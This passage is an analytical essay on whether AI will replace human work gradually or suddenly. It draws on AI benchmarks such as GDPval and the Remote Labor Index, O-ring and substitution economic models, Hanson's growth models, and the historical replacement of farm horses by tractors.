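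Two older crossings show clearer signs of a jump. The best entry in the ImageNet contest got 28% of pictures wrong in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 15% wrong. That gain of about 11 percentage points, after a gain of only two the year before, put AlexNet around four years ahead of the earlier trend, or between five and six years ahead if one measures proportional improvement. AI Impacts doesn't call the jump robust, because the earlier trend consists of a single year's change. The jump was still large compared with the differences between people. The 2011 winner was about as accurate as the worst of AI Impacts' five volunteers, and AlexNet beat three, possibly four, of them.

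AlphaGo is the other case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, other teams had already improved Go programs with deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, and counting their work would slightly shrink AlphaGo's lead over the trend. DeepMind also ran versions of AlphaGo on very different amounts of hardware, so the size of the jump depends partly on which version one plots. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind. If DeepMind's second-best design was nearly as strong as AlphaGo, the advance looked sudden to outsiders only because they hadn't seen the intermediate versions.

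AlphaGo's jump came near the end of Go programs' rise from beginner to best human, which had already taken almost three decades. In January 2015, before AlphaGo appeared, Grace had described them as getting close to the best players. The jump let programs reach the top sooner, but they had passed most human players long before. AlexNet's jump came as machines entered the human range, so they passed many people at once. This is closer to what a step change in ability would require, though only for one narrow task.

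Even within forecasting, machines overtake people at different times on different kinds of questions. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Experts consulted for the *Agenda* thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They expected it to catch up gradually, and did not think its ability would "flip like a switch" once it understood what a conditional question was.

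## Whether jobs are overtaken task by task or all at once

Many jobs need several abilities together. A delivery driver who can't park isn't useful, for example, whereas a forecaster who is weak at conditional questions still can be. In jobs like delivery driving, a machine could be far better than people at most of the work and still be worth little as a replacement. Its value might then rise suddenly when it masters the last part.

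AI Impacts lists the uneven-skills argument separately from the human-competition threshold. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job. By the time it is good enough at its weakest part, it should be far better than people at others. For example, AI Impacts suggests that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to go anywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common.

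Language models have uneven abilities. The 2025 forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, although the same model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single number can capture such a mixture without arbitrary choices about which abilities matter. An employer still has to decide what the machine's work is worth, and that depends on how the parts of the job combine.

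### A job with ten steps

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its value is then the product of the ten success rates.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A person who succeeds 95% of the time at every step | 0.95¹⁰ | 0.60 |
| A machine at 99% on nine steps and 50% on the last | 0.99⁹ × 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The machine on nine steps and the person on the last | 0.99⁹ × 0.95 | 0.87 |
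| A machine at 99% on every step | 0.99¹⁰ | 0.90 |

The first machine beats the person at nine of the ten steps, but an employer who must choose one of them for the whole job keeps the person. If a new version of the machine raises the success rate on the last step from 50% to 99%, the employer switches to the machine, and output rises from 0.60 to 0.90. If the person and the first machine can share the job, output is already 0.87, and the new version adds less than 0.04.

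Even when nobody can divide the job, uneven skills don't produce a jump by themselves. If the machine improves gradually at the last step, it equals the person overall once it succeeds there about two-thirds of the time, because it is better at the other nine steps. The employer switches at that point, when output is 0.60, and output climbs from there, as in the translator example. A jump requires something like a driving test, which the machine fails if it is worse than a person at any step. The employer must then wait until the machine succeeds at the last step 95% of the time, and output goes from 0.60 to 0.87 in one day.

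One of AI Impacts' two replies to the uneven-skills argument is that new processes replace old ones all the time in every industry, while large discontinuities are rare, so such replacements can't often cause them. It admits that some of these jumps may have gone unnoticed because they resemble the first sale of a new product or are hard to measure.

The more important reply is that machines can usually help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts grants that a person with a machine is less efficient than a system designed as a whole, and that some abilities can't be shared. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver who still has to steer can't use its speed.

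### Reliability, speed and weak links

The rule of multiplying success rates comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes another economist, David Autor, explaining that one failed step ruins the whole product, and that making any step more reliable increases the value of improving the others. In the ten-step job, raising the last step from 50% to 99% adds 0.45 if the other nine are at 99%, more than twenty times the 0.02 it adds if they are at 70%.

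Autor uses the model to argue that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable. Someone's work could therefore gain value for years as machines take over other parts of her job, then lose it quickly when they take over the part she still does.

Speed can produce a much larger effect than reliability. To illustrate AI Impacts' exception, suppose each step takes a person an hour and a machine 36 seconds. The whole job takes the person ten hours. If the machine does nine steps, the job takes 65 minutes, and if it does all ten, six minutes. Automating the last step makes the work eleven times as fast, a larger speedup than automating the other nine. The machine was presumably just as fast at the last step while it was still unreliable, so the full speedup comes as soon as the machine is reliable enough to do that step.

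Economists usually combine tasks with a formula that covers all these cases:

output = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and ρ sets how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If ρ is 1, the tasks add up, as in the earlier model of many thresholds. If ρ is below zero, the tasks that get done least limit how much the others can add to output, and economists call them weak links or bottlenecks.

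Suppose machines have increased the output of nine out of ten tasks a hundredfold and then do the same for the tenth. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes at that last stage. In the middle column, people were still doing only as much of the tenth task as they always had before machines took it over. In the right-hand column, everyone who used to do the other nine tasks had moved to the tenth, so people were doing ten times as much of it.

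| How tasks combine | Last task automated, nobody had moved | Last task automated, everyone had moved |
|---|---|---|
| Added up (ρ = 1) | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Multiplied (ρ = 0) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Weak links (ρ = −1) | 11 times | 1.9 times |
| Only the scarcest task counts | 100 times | 10 times |

The argument for a late jump is therefore strong when tasks are poor substitutes for each other and workers can't move to the bottleneck. If only a few specialists can do the last task, the middle column applies. A late jump also requires the machine to be a hundred times as productive as a human at the last task as soon as it can do it at all. If it starts at human level and improves from there, output rises without a jump.

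*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, includes bottlenecks of this kind between automated and human tasks. It uses a single, fixed value of ρ for how well people and AI can replace each other. According to the paper, this is quite simplified, and the real relationship is probably richer and changes over time. A forecast of a late jump from such a model is therefore unreliable if its value for ρ is wrong.

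### The cost of dividing a job

When people and machines share a job, someone has to tell the machine what to do, wait for the result and check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how firms' gains from automation depend on the order of tasks in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do.

To see why order matters, suppose each step takes a person an hour, the machine's time is free, and each handover between them takes 40 minutes. Giving the machine a single step in the middle of the job saves 60 minutes of work but adds 80 minutes of handovers, because the work has to go to the machine and come back. Giving it two neighbouring steps saves 120 minutes and still adds only 80. An employer will therefore wait until the machine can do both steps and then automate them together. Once the machine does everything except one step in the middle, replacing the person who does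 that step saves her hour of work and two handovers. That is 140 minutes, more than twice the time the step itself takes.

When people share a job with a machine, they can also spend the time they save on the steps they keep, which the ten-step example leaves out. Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten steps and makes half as many mistakes at a step when she spends twice as long on it. A machine that fails 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as she does, is then just worth using for one step, because she can spread the spare hour over the other nine. She gives up roughly one more step for each percentage point that the machine's failure rate falls. She keeps the last step until the machine fails less than 0.5% of the time, because she can spend all ten hours on it.

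In this example the handover is gradual, and the machine is useful well before parity. But an employer who pays a full day's wage for one step would probably dismiss the worker sooner, and the saving would come all at once. Other versions of the model also produce sudden changes. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find that automation happens in jumps in an O-ring model because of how workers reallocate their time.

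Differences between workers make some of these jumps more gradual. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks each and assumes that firms group people of similar overall value. One worker might succeed 90% of the time at the first task and 80% at the second, while an equally valuable colleague does the reverse. A machine that succeeds 85% of the time at the first task would help only the colleague, so even a firm whose workers are all equally good has reason to bring it in gradually.

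### Separate tasks and whole projects

If jobs are like chains, machines should do much better on separate tasks than on whole pieces of work. Two studies from October 2025 allow this comparison. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested machines on separate tasks. It covered 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks took an expert seven hours on average.

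For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the machine's work with a human expert's. They were not told which was which, though they may sometimes have recognised a model's style. They judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases. (The paper also describes this as just over half, which must be a mistake.) The scores of OpenAI's own models had risen roughly linearly.

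In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on whole projects. They bought past work from freelancers, including animated videos, architectural plans and computer games, and gave the systems the client's original instructions and files. The 240 projects had taken people 29 hours and cost about $630 on average. Three judges decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best system, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheaper projects and made up 1.2% of the total price.

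Many of the failures were basic. Judges found corrupted files in 18% of the machines' submissions and incomplete work in 36%, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A client who receives a broken file gets nothing from the parts the machine did well.

Scores have risen quickly since then. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was passing 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase may come from giving the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their drafts. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

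Whether the rise from 16% to 41% in four months counts as a jump depends on the earlier trend. The best score had been doubling about every three months. At that pace it would have reached 41% in a little over four months, so measured against that trend, the discontinuity in Fable 5.2's score is close to zero. Measured against a straight line through the earlier scores, the new score is about eleven months ahead. The score can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, but it needn't follow a straight line either, and there are too few scores to tell which curve is right.

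The results also support AI Impacts' point that machines can help before they replace anyone. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that experts could save time and money by asking a model first and doing the task themselves whenever its work wasn't good enough. In the freelance study, judges needed only 11 minutes on average to decide whether a project was acceptable. Clients would probably need longer, since the judges had a professional's version for comparison. Still, checking takes so much less time than 29 hours of work that a machine doesn't have to succeed very often to be worth trying. The time saved grows with the machine's success rate, with no jump at the point where it can do all the projects.

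### Small errors or missing skills

If a freelance project required success at five separate tasks, that would roughly explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, since 0.476⁵ is 2.4%. This explanation seems plausible because the average project took people about four times as long as the average GDPval task.

But if it were right, longer projects should fail more often. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models could not do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The skills required probably explain more of the gap between the two studies. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects need video, sound or 3D design.

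The large MIT survey of ordinary work tasks supports the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings of models' answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without changes, and 4 to 6 meant that it was useful after editing. The success rate fell by less than seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. If the longer task were a chain of ten equally hard parts, a model that succeeded 60% of the time on the short task would succeed on the long one only 0.6% of the time.

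Software may be more like a chain. In METR's data, success falls about four times as steeply with task length as in the MIT survey. Mertens and colleagues considered whether their workers had misjudged how long tasks take, which would make the survey's slope look flatter than it is. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5. They suspect the kind of work matters more, since a program, unlike a letter to a customer, usually has one correct behaviour.

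The survey by Mertens and colleagues gave models everything they needed for each task in a single prompt, so it didn't test whether they could do a series of tasks without help. The survey's authors project that models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. If failures are independent, a model would then complete a chain of ten such tasks roughly 28% to 74% of the time. Machines would therefore overtake humans later at jobs that depend on such chains than at the separate tasks.

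Whole jobs wouldn't be automated much more suddenly than single tasks. A ten-task chain reaches 5% success when each task is at 74%, and 95% success when each task is at 99.5%. If a single task takes about 16 years to go from 5% to 95%, the chain takes between 11 and 12. So when many small risks of failure add up, full automation comes later and takes somewhat less time, but it is still gradual. A missing skill could produce a sharper change, because a project that needs that skill fails every time until the machine acquires it.

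### One missing skill in many jobs

If every job had a different last obstacle, machines would overtake humans in different jobs at different times, and the overall change would again be gradual. Value would jump at full replacement only if the same missing skill held machines back in many jobs.

A machine that learned to check its own work reliably could plausibly improve in several fields at once. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to systems that couldn't verify their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. The Center for AI Safety later built an AI judge, which accepted 18% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has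 to open the 3D model in the right program to see this.

Mazeika and colleagues also give a reason why full replacement might differ from earlier automation. When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. The researchers argue that an AI capable of all current remote work would probably have general abilities much like a person's, so it could also take on new kinds of jobs as they appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that humans are a moving target would then be much weaker. Until such an AI exists, displaced workers can move to other tasks and add to output there. Once it does, they might find no other computer-based work to move to, and the machines' market share could rise abruptly.

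The remaining weaknesses may, however, be scattered. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to keep failing at some tasks that seem obvious to people. If these failures have little in common, no single new skill would make thousands of jobs fully automatable at once. They also warn against reading too much into such failures, because even a system with outstanding general intelligence can have them.

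Individual AI weaknesses have sometimes disappeared very quickly. One reader of *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* tried the 269-word task on OpenAI's o3, which succeeded. The same reader said that o3 came out a day after another post about such failures and did much better than earlier models on that post's examples. A second reader expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. The writer replied that sharp differences between what a model can and can't do would remain, so AI might soon be superhuman at advanced mathematics but only moderately good at ordering pizza. Both could be right, because people can notice new weaknesses as old ones disappear.

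Another possible shared obstacle is working out what the job requires. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI. They expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that machines can take over a whole profession. GDPval gave models all the context they needed, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse with less. The Remote Labor Index left out work such as tutoring and project management, which involves dealing with clients or a team.

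Epoch has therefore tested models on its own staff's work, where they have to find the relevant context themselves. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. In a later round, none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model that meets about two-thirds of a job's requirements may therefore not be worth two-thirds of an employee. The sample is small and comes from a single organisation, but Fable 5.2 fell short there in the same month that Anthropic announced its 41.3% on freelance projects.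 A machine can thus already complete many whole projects for clients without being able to replace the person who does such work every day.

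## Price, copying and investment, and the replacement of horses

A machine can do a job as well as a person and still cost too much to use. It can also do the job worse and still be the better buy, because an employer compares what is left after paying for the work:

employer's gain = value of the work − cost

| Who does the work | Value per day | Cost per day | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
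| Human translator | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Cheap but worse machine | 180 | 10 | 170 |
| Better but expensive machine | 330 | 400 | −70 |

Employers use the cheap machine even though its translations are worth 40% less than the human's, and they would have switched to it as soon as its translations were worth more than 110. Nobody uses the expensive machine, although it is 10% better than the human. Equal skill is therefore a poor guide to when employers switch. Price parity, the point at which a machine does a task to the same standard as a person for the same cost, is a separate milestone from equal skill.

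The amount of translation can fall at the switch, even though the employer's gain doesn't jump. If the cheap machine takes over when its work is worth 110, the employer gets translation worth 190 less than before. Suppose the translator moves to a job where she produces 200. After paying for the machine, total output is 110 − 10 + 200 = 300, the same as before. If she finds no other work, total output is 100. Cheap, mediocre machines can therefore take a large market share while total output shrinks for a time.

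Suppose a machine has always translated as well as the human but costs 1,600 a day, and its cost halves every year. After three years it costs 200 a day, the same as the human. A year later it saves the employer 100 a day, half of the most it could ever save. This would feel abrupt, although the cost fell by half that year, as it did every other year. In a country where translators earn a tenth as much, the machine matches their wage more than three years later, so differences in wages spread out the switch to machines much as differences in skill do.

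A low price doesn't always make up for poor work. Where a job has a minimum standard, such as building a bridge that won't fall down, customers won't use a machine until it meets that standard, and by then it may cost far less than a person.

### What copying adds

Once a company has one machine that can do a job, it can make more of them, and a copy of a program needs only a computer to run on. This is the strongest reply to the claim that output merely changes slope at parity. A standard economic formula shows why:

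output = K^a × (L + M)^(1 − a)

Here K is capital such as factories, L is the number of people working, and M is the number of machine workers, each as productive as one person. The exponent a is capital's share of income, often about a third. With a fixed number of factories, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as the workforce grows.

Firms don't build machine workers while a machine worker costs more than the wage. Once it costs less, they keep adding machine workers until the wage falls to the machine's cost. If a is a third, the workforce has to grow eightfold for the wage to halve. So by the time a machine costs half the original wage, firms have added seven machine workers for every person, and output has quadrupled with no new factories.

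Even here, output does not jump at price parity. When machines are 1% cheaper than people used to be, output is only 2% higher. But if the cost of machines halves every two years, output that used to be flat now doubles every year.

Most of the extra output pays for the machines, though. If output rises from 100 to 400, the machine workers cost 233, which leaves 167. People's wages fall from 67 to 33, while factory owners' income rises from 33 to 133. Close to price parity, the first machine workers cost almost as much as they add, so when output is 2% higher, the gain after paying for them is only about 0.01%.

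The economist Robin Hanson built a fuller model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), having announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in 1998. In his main example, labour's share of output is 25%, ordinary computers' share is 2% and other capital's is 50%. The total is below 100% because he assumes that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. Growth is then:

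growth = (technology + labour share × population growth + computer share × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital share − computer share)

- Before machines can replace people: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year
- Afterwards: (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

When computers take over a quarter of the economy's inputs, that quarter grows as fast as falling computer prices allow, rather than only as fast as the population. The divisor matters because the economy also reinvests part of the extra output in more computers and factories. World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

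In one year at the new rate, output grows as much as it would in about ten and a half years at the old rate. Someone who measured it once a year would record a discontinuity of about nine and a half years, just short of what AI Impacts calls moderate. With monthly figures, the largest discontinuity would be about nine months. So copying can raise the growth rate tenfold without a sudden jump in output.

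Hanson assumes that firms can produce machine workers and factories instantly. Chip plants and power stations take years to build, so the real change would be slower. His simplest model also makes machines competitive at every human job at the same moment, which he considers less realistic than gradual automation.

In a second version, people's advantage over machines varies from job to job, and machines first take the jobs where it is smallest. Suppose the advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way through this order as in one a quarter of the way through. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. Output per person would rise 2.25-fold in that time, but people would do only a third as many kinds of job, so wages would fall by a quarter.

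Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so faster growth brings faster progress. In this version, lowering labour's share from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to just over one, while the same change in the main model cuts it only to 14. This apparent threshold comes from choosing numbers that leave the divisor close to zero, where tiny changes have very large effects. Hanson prefers the more conservative model.

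### Why copying needs something else to cause a jump

AI Impacts considered the argument that once someone has built one advanced AI, huge numbers could follow almost immediately. It thought this argument was confused. Almost every product, and especially software, takes much more work to make the first time than to make again. If easy copying caused jumps, they would be very common.

According to AI Impacts, copying can make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how copying could start one, because a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that people have already copied widely. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good. People are also in no hurry to switch.

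AI Impacts gave the same answer to a related argument about computing power. Developers need far more computation to train an AI system than to run it, so the hardware that trained the first human-level system could run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts thought it was more likely to have missed a stronger version of this argument.

The audio-player answer is convincing only where people already use the slightly worse program. The first machine worker cheap enough to hire replaces a person, whom nobody can copy. Until then, computers do other things, as in Hanson's model. But this replacement doesn't make value jump either, because the first machine workers cost nearly as much as the value they add. Value would jump only if the machine were much cheaper than a person on the first day that employers could use it.

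A jump in value is most likely in work with a minimum standard. Suppose driving software costs a tenth of a driver's wage, but regulators ban it until it is as safe as a human driver. On the day they approve it, every transport company wants it. If any modern truck can run the software, most of the switch could happen within weeks. But if only 2% of trucks have the necessary sensors, and that number doubles every year, equipping the rest takes more than five years.

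AI Impacts conceded in 2018 that if human-level software had been developed then, it might have spread very fast because it would have been so much better than what computers were already doing. It added that such software would already have been a discontinuity in other ways. The driving example requires only a low price and a rule that makes the software worthless until it passes, not a sudden improvement in ability. So copying can contribute to a step in value even if skill improves smoothly.

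Much office work has no such rule, and Mertens and colleagues found that language models could already do a good deal of it. An employer who already uses one of these models will replace it with a slightly better one, as in the audio-player case.

### Spending money to cross a threshold early

AI Impacts uses guns to explain why early spending by investors should prevent most jumps in value. Suppose guns now fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Gun makers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to produce the faster gun. Gun speeds might jump, but neither the maker nor the buyer would see a large jump in value for money.

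For example, suppose an ordinary gun is worth 100 to its buyer and costs 50, a value-to-cost ratio of 2. The first fast gun is worth 10,000 but costs 4,500, so the ratio rises only to 2.2. If the fast gun's cost then halves every two years, it takes 13 years to fall to 50. The ratio therefore rises a hundredfold over 13 years rather than all at once.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theory, but nuclear weapons seem to fit it. They brought a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of weight, but not obviously per dollar.

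The argument assumes that investors know where the threshold is and what happens beyond it. If they think there is only a one-in-ten chance that guns become so useful at 500 metres per second, they will spend at most about a tenth of the potential gain. If guns do become that useful, most of the gain will be a surprise. With AI, test results show roughly how close machines are to human skill, but not how much machines will be worth when they match it. The gap between success on freelance projects and failure to meet Epoch's standard for employees shows how hard this is to predict.

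It also assumes that investors can speed up progress by as much as they want by spending more. A gun maker might reach 500 metres per second by using expensive steel and fitting every barrel by hand. But if the only way is a powder that nobody has invented, extra spending may achieve little for years, and the powder could be cheap from the day someone discovers it. AI can advance in both ways. A new algorithm is more like the powder, but developers can also buy more computing power. AI Impacts argues that if this brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it before reaching human level.

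Investors will also spend heavily only if they expect to keep a good part of the reward. If competitors will soon copy a system and drive down its price, its developer might earn only 5% of what it is worth to users. The developer would then have no reason to spend more than that 5%, and most of the gain would go to users when the system appeared.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument limits jumps only in value for money. Suppose a company spends $90 billion developing a system whose copies will be worth $100 billion to users after running costs. The project barely pays for itself, as the argument implies. But the company spends the money over several years before release, and the benefits may all begin on the same day, so total output could still rise sharply. The argument applies even less to power, since a new bomb threatens a country however much it cost to develop.

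### How quickly the horses disappeared

Horses are a useful test because, like people, they once did a wide range of work. Jones says the United States had 25 million horses in 1920 and that 90% of them disappeared between 1930 and 1950. His first figure is roughly right if it includes mules. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918.

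His second figure is much too high for farm animals. Olmstead and Rhode used census data to estimate how much pulling power animals and tractors supplied:

| Year | Animal power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 97% | 72% (1959) |

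Animal power fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950. If the number of animals had fallen by 90% in those twenty years, the average animal would have had to become almost five times as strong. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* puts the number of farm horses and mules at more than 26 million in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, a fall of nearly 90%, but over forty years rather than twenty.

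Jones's description fits horses in towns and other places off the farm much better. Their number fell 89% in 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, presumably because of cars and trucks. The fall was steepest after 1920. But by then these horses made up less than a tenth of the country's horses and mules.

Tractors took a little over thirty years to go from about 10% of farm pulling power to 90%. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to make the same increase, so the tractor spread slightly more slowly than most. The benefits also grew gradually. US Department of Agriculture figures suggest that tractors were saving about 1.7 billion hours of farm work a year by 1944. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the annual saving was at least 3.4 billion hours by 1960, equal to the work of about 1.7 million people.

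### Which farms and tasks switched first

Farmers replaced their horses with tractors gradually. The tractors of the early 1900s were huge machines that could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both, and was among the first tractors that could power the equipment they pulled. Rubber tyres, which one large manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. Most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

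In the meantime, many farmers kept both. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules, and by 1954 about a third did. This supports AI Impacts' point that a machine's advantage varies by task, so even on one farm, tractors did not match horses at every task at the same time. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (2018) also finds that growth in the number of users explains only part of the tractor's spread.

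One change within the tractor market was much quicker. The standard type of tractor, which couldn't cultivate growing crops, fell from about 92% of tractors sold for use in the United States in 1925 to 4% in 1940. Few farmers wanted a tractor that did part of the job once they could buy one that did nearly all of it. This resembles the late rise in value when a machine masters a missing task, although the newer tractors mostly replaced older machines.

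Farm size mattered too. In 1940, 23% of all farms had a tractor, compared with more than three-quarters of those producing between $6,000 and $10,000 a year. Olmstead and Rhode find that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors, in turn, led farms to grow. In a 1916 study, about a third of the Illinois farmers who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres. Small farms could sometimes use a tractor without buying one, by hiring someone else's.

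The real price of horses also more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and feed prices fell. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this kept horses competitive for longer, especially in the South. In a group of southern states including Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South to reduce the local supply. A similar effect could slow the replacement of people if they accepted lower wages to keep their jobs.

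Expectations and investment shifted from horses to tractors much faster than the number of horses fell. Horses can work for many years, so farmers kept using those they had while breeders produced too few to replace them. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and male donkeys in the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population. From the mid-1920s, apart from the worst of the Depression, horses made up just 15% to 30% of new pulling power.

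Manuelli and Seshadri disagree that horse prices had much effect. In their model, holding these prices at their 1910 level hardly changes how fast tractors spread, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of using horses. Labour mattered more. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled in the 1940s, which made it expensive to keep people working with horses. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model puts the number of tractors in the late 1950s about 30% too low. Tractor quality also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, and leaving this out makes the model's figures far too low.

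Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation fits the idea that buyers compare costs as well as skill. But their model doesn't independently predict the whole history, because they chose some of its numbers to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output matched the data. It also predicts a steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than actually happened.

The model includes an estimate of how readily farmers replaced one kind of power with the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and here it is 5.46. It works much like the exponent m in the contest formula:

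tractor work ÷ horse work = constant × (cost of horse work ÷ cost of tractor work)^5.46

The cost of tractors relative to horses therefore has to fall by about 55% for tractors to go from doing 10% of the work to 90%. If horses and tractors had been perfect substitutes, the cheaper one would have done all the work, however small the difference in cost. The estimate suggests that farmers were very sensitive to cost but did not all switch at a single threshold.

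### Whether people are in the same position as horses

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2025 that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate. His first reason is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of workers at every task. If an AI system is worth a thousand human programmers but only two human economists, people can specialise in economics, where they are less far behind.

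The elasticity of 5.46 gives Tabarrok some support, because economists' estimates for workers with and without a university degree are just under 2. At an elasticity of 2, relative cost has to change ninefold for one group to go from 10% of the work to 90%. But nobody has a comparably long record for people and AI, and the elasticity between them may rise if developers succeed in making AI's skills more even. The history of the tractor also supports Tabarrok less than he suggests. Tractors could plough well years before they could cultivate growing crops or haul well, so horses had tasks to specialise in too, which delayed their replacement but didn't prevent it.

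His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring for the work where the gap is smallest. Suppose the number of AI systems is fixed. If a person does an hour of economics, she frees half an hour of a machine's time. In that half hour, the machine can do as much programming as a person would in 500 hours. Her work is extremely valuable, although the machine is better at both jobs.

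Critics reply that the number of machines isn't fixed. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, but copying a program takes minutes if there is a computer to run it. Instead of hiring the economist to free half an hour of machine time, an employer can buy another half-hour. This puts a limit on her pay:

highest hourly wage = cost of a machine hour × (her output per hour ÷ the machine's output per hour)

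If a machine hour costs $10 and a worker produces half as much per hour as the machine at the task where she compares best, nobody has a reason to pay her more than $5 an hour. Comparative advantage still gets her a job, but if she needs $4 an hour to live on, the job can't support her once a machine hour costs less than $8. A shortage of computers would keep the price of machine time, and therefore her wage, higher for a while.

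The same happens in Hanson's model with many kinds of job. In that model, a person's wage equals what a machine worker earns, multiplied by the person's advantage at the job on the border between human and machine work. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if that advantage has a limit, but they can keep rising if people retain some tasks where their advantage grows fast enough. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether such tasks will remain, which comparative advantage alone doesn't determine.

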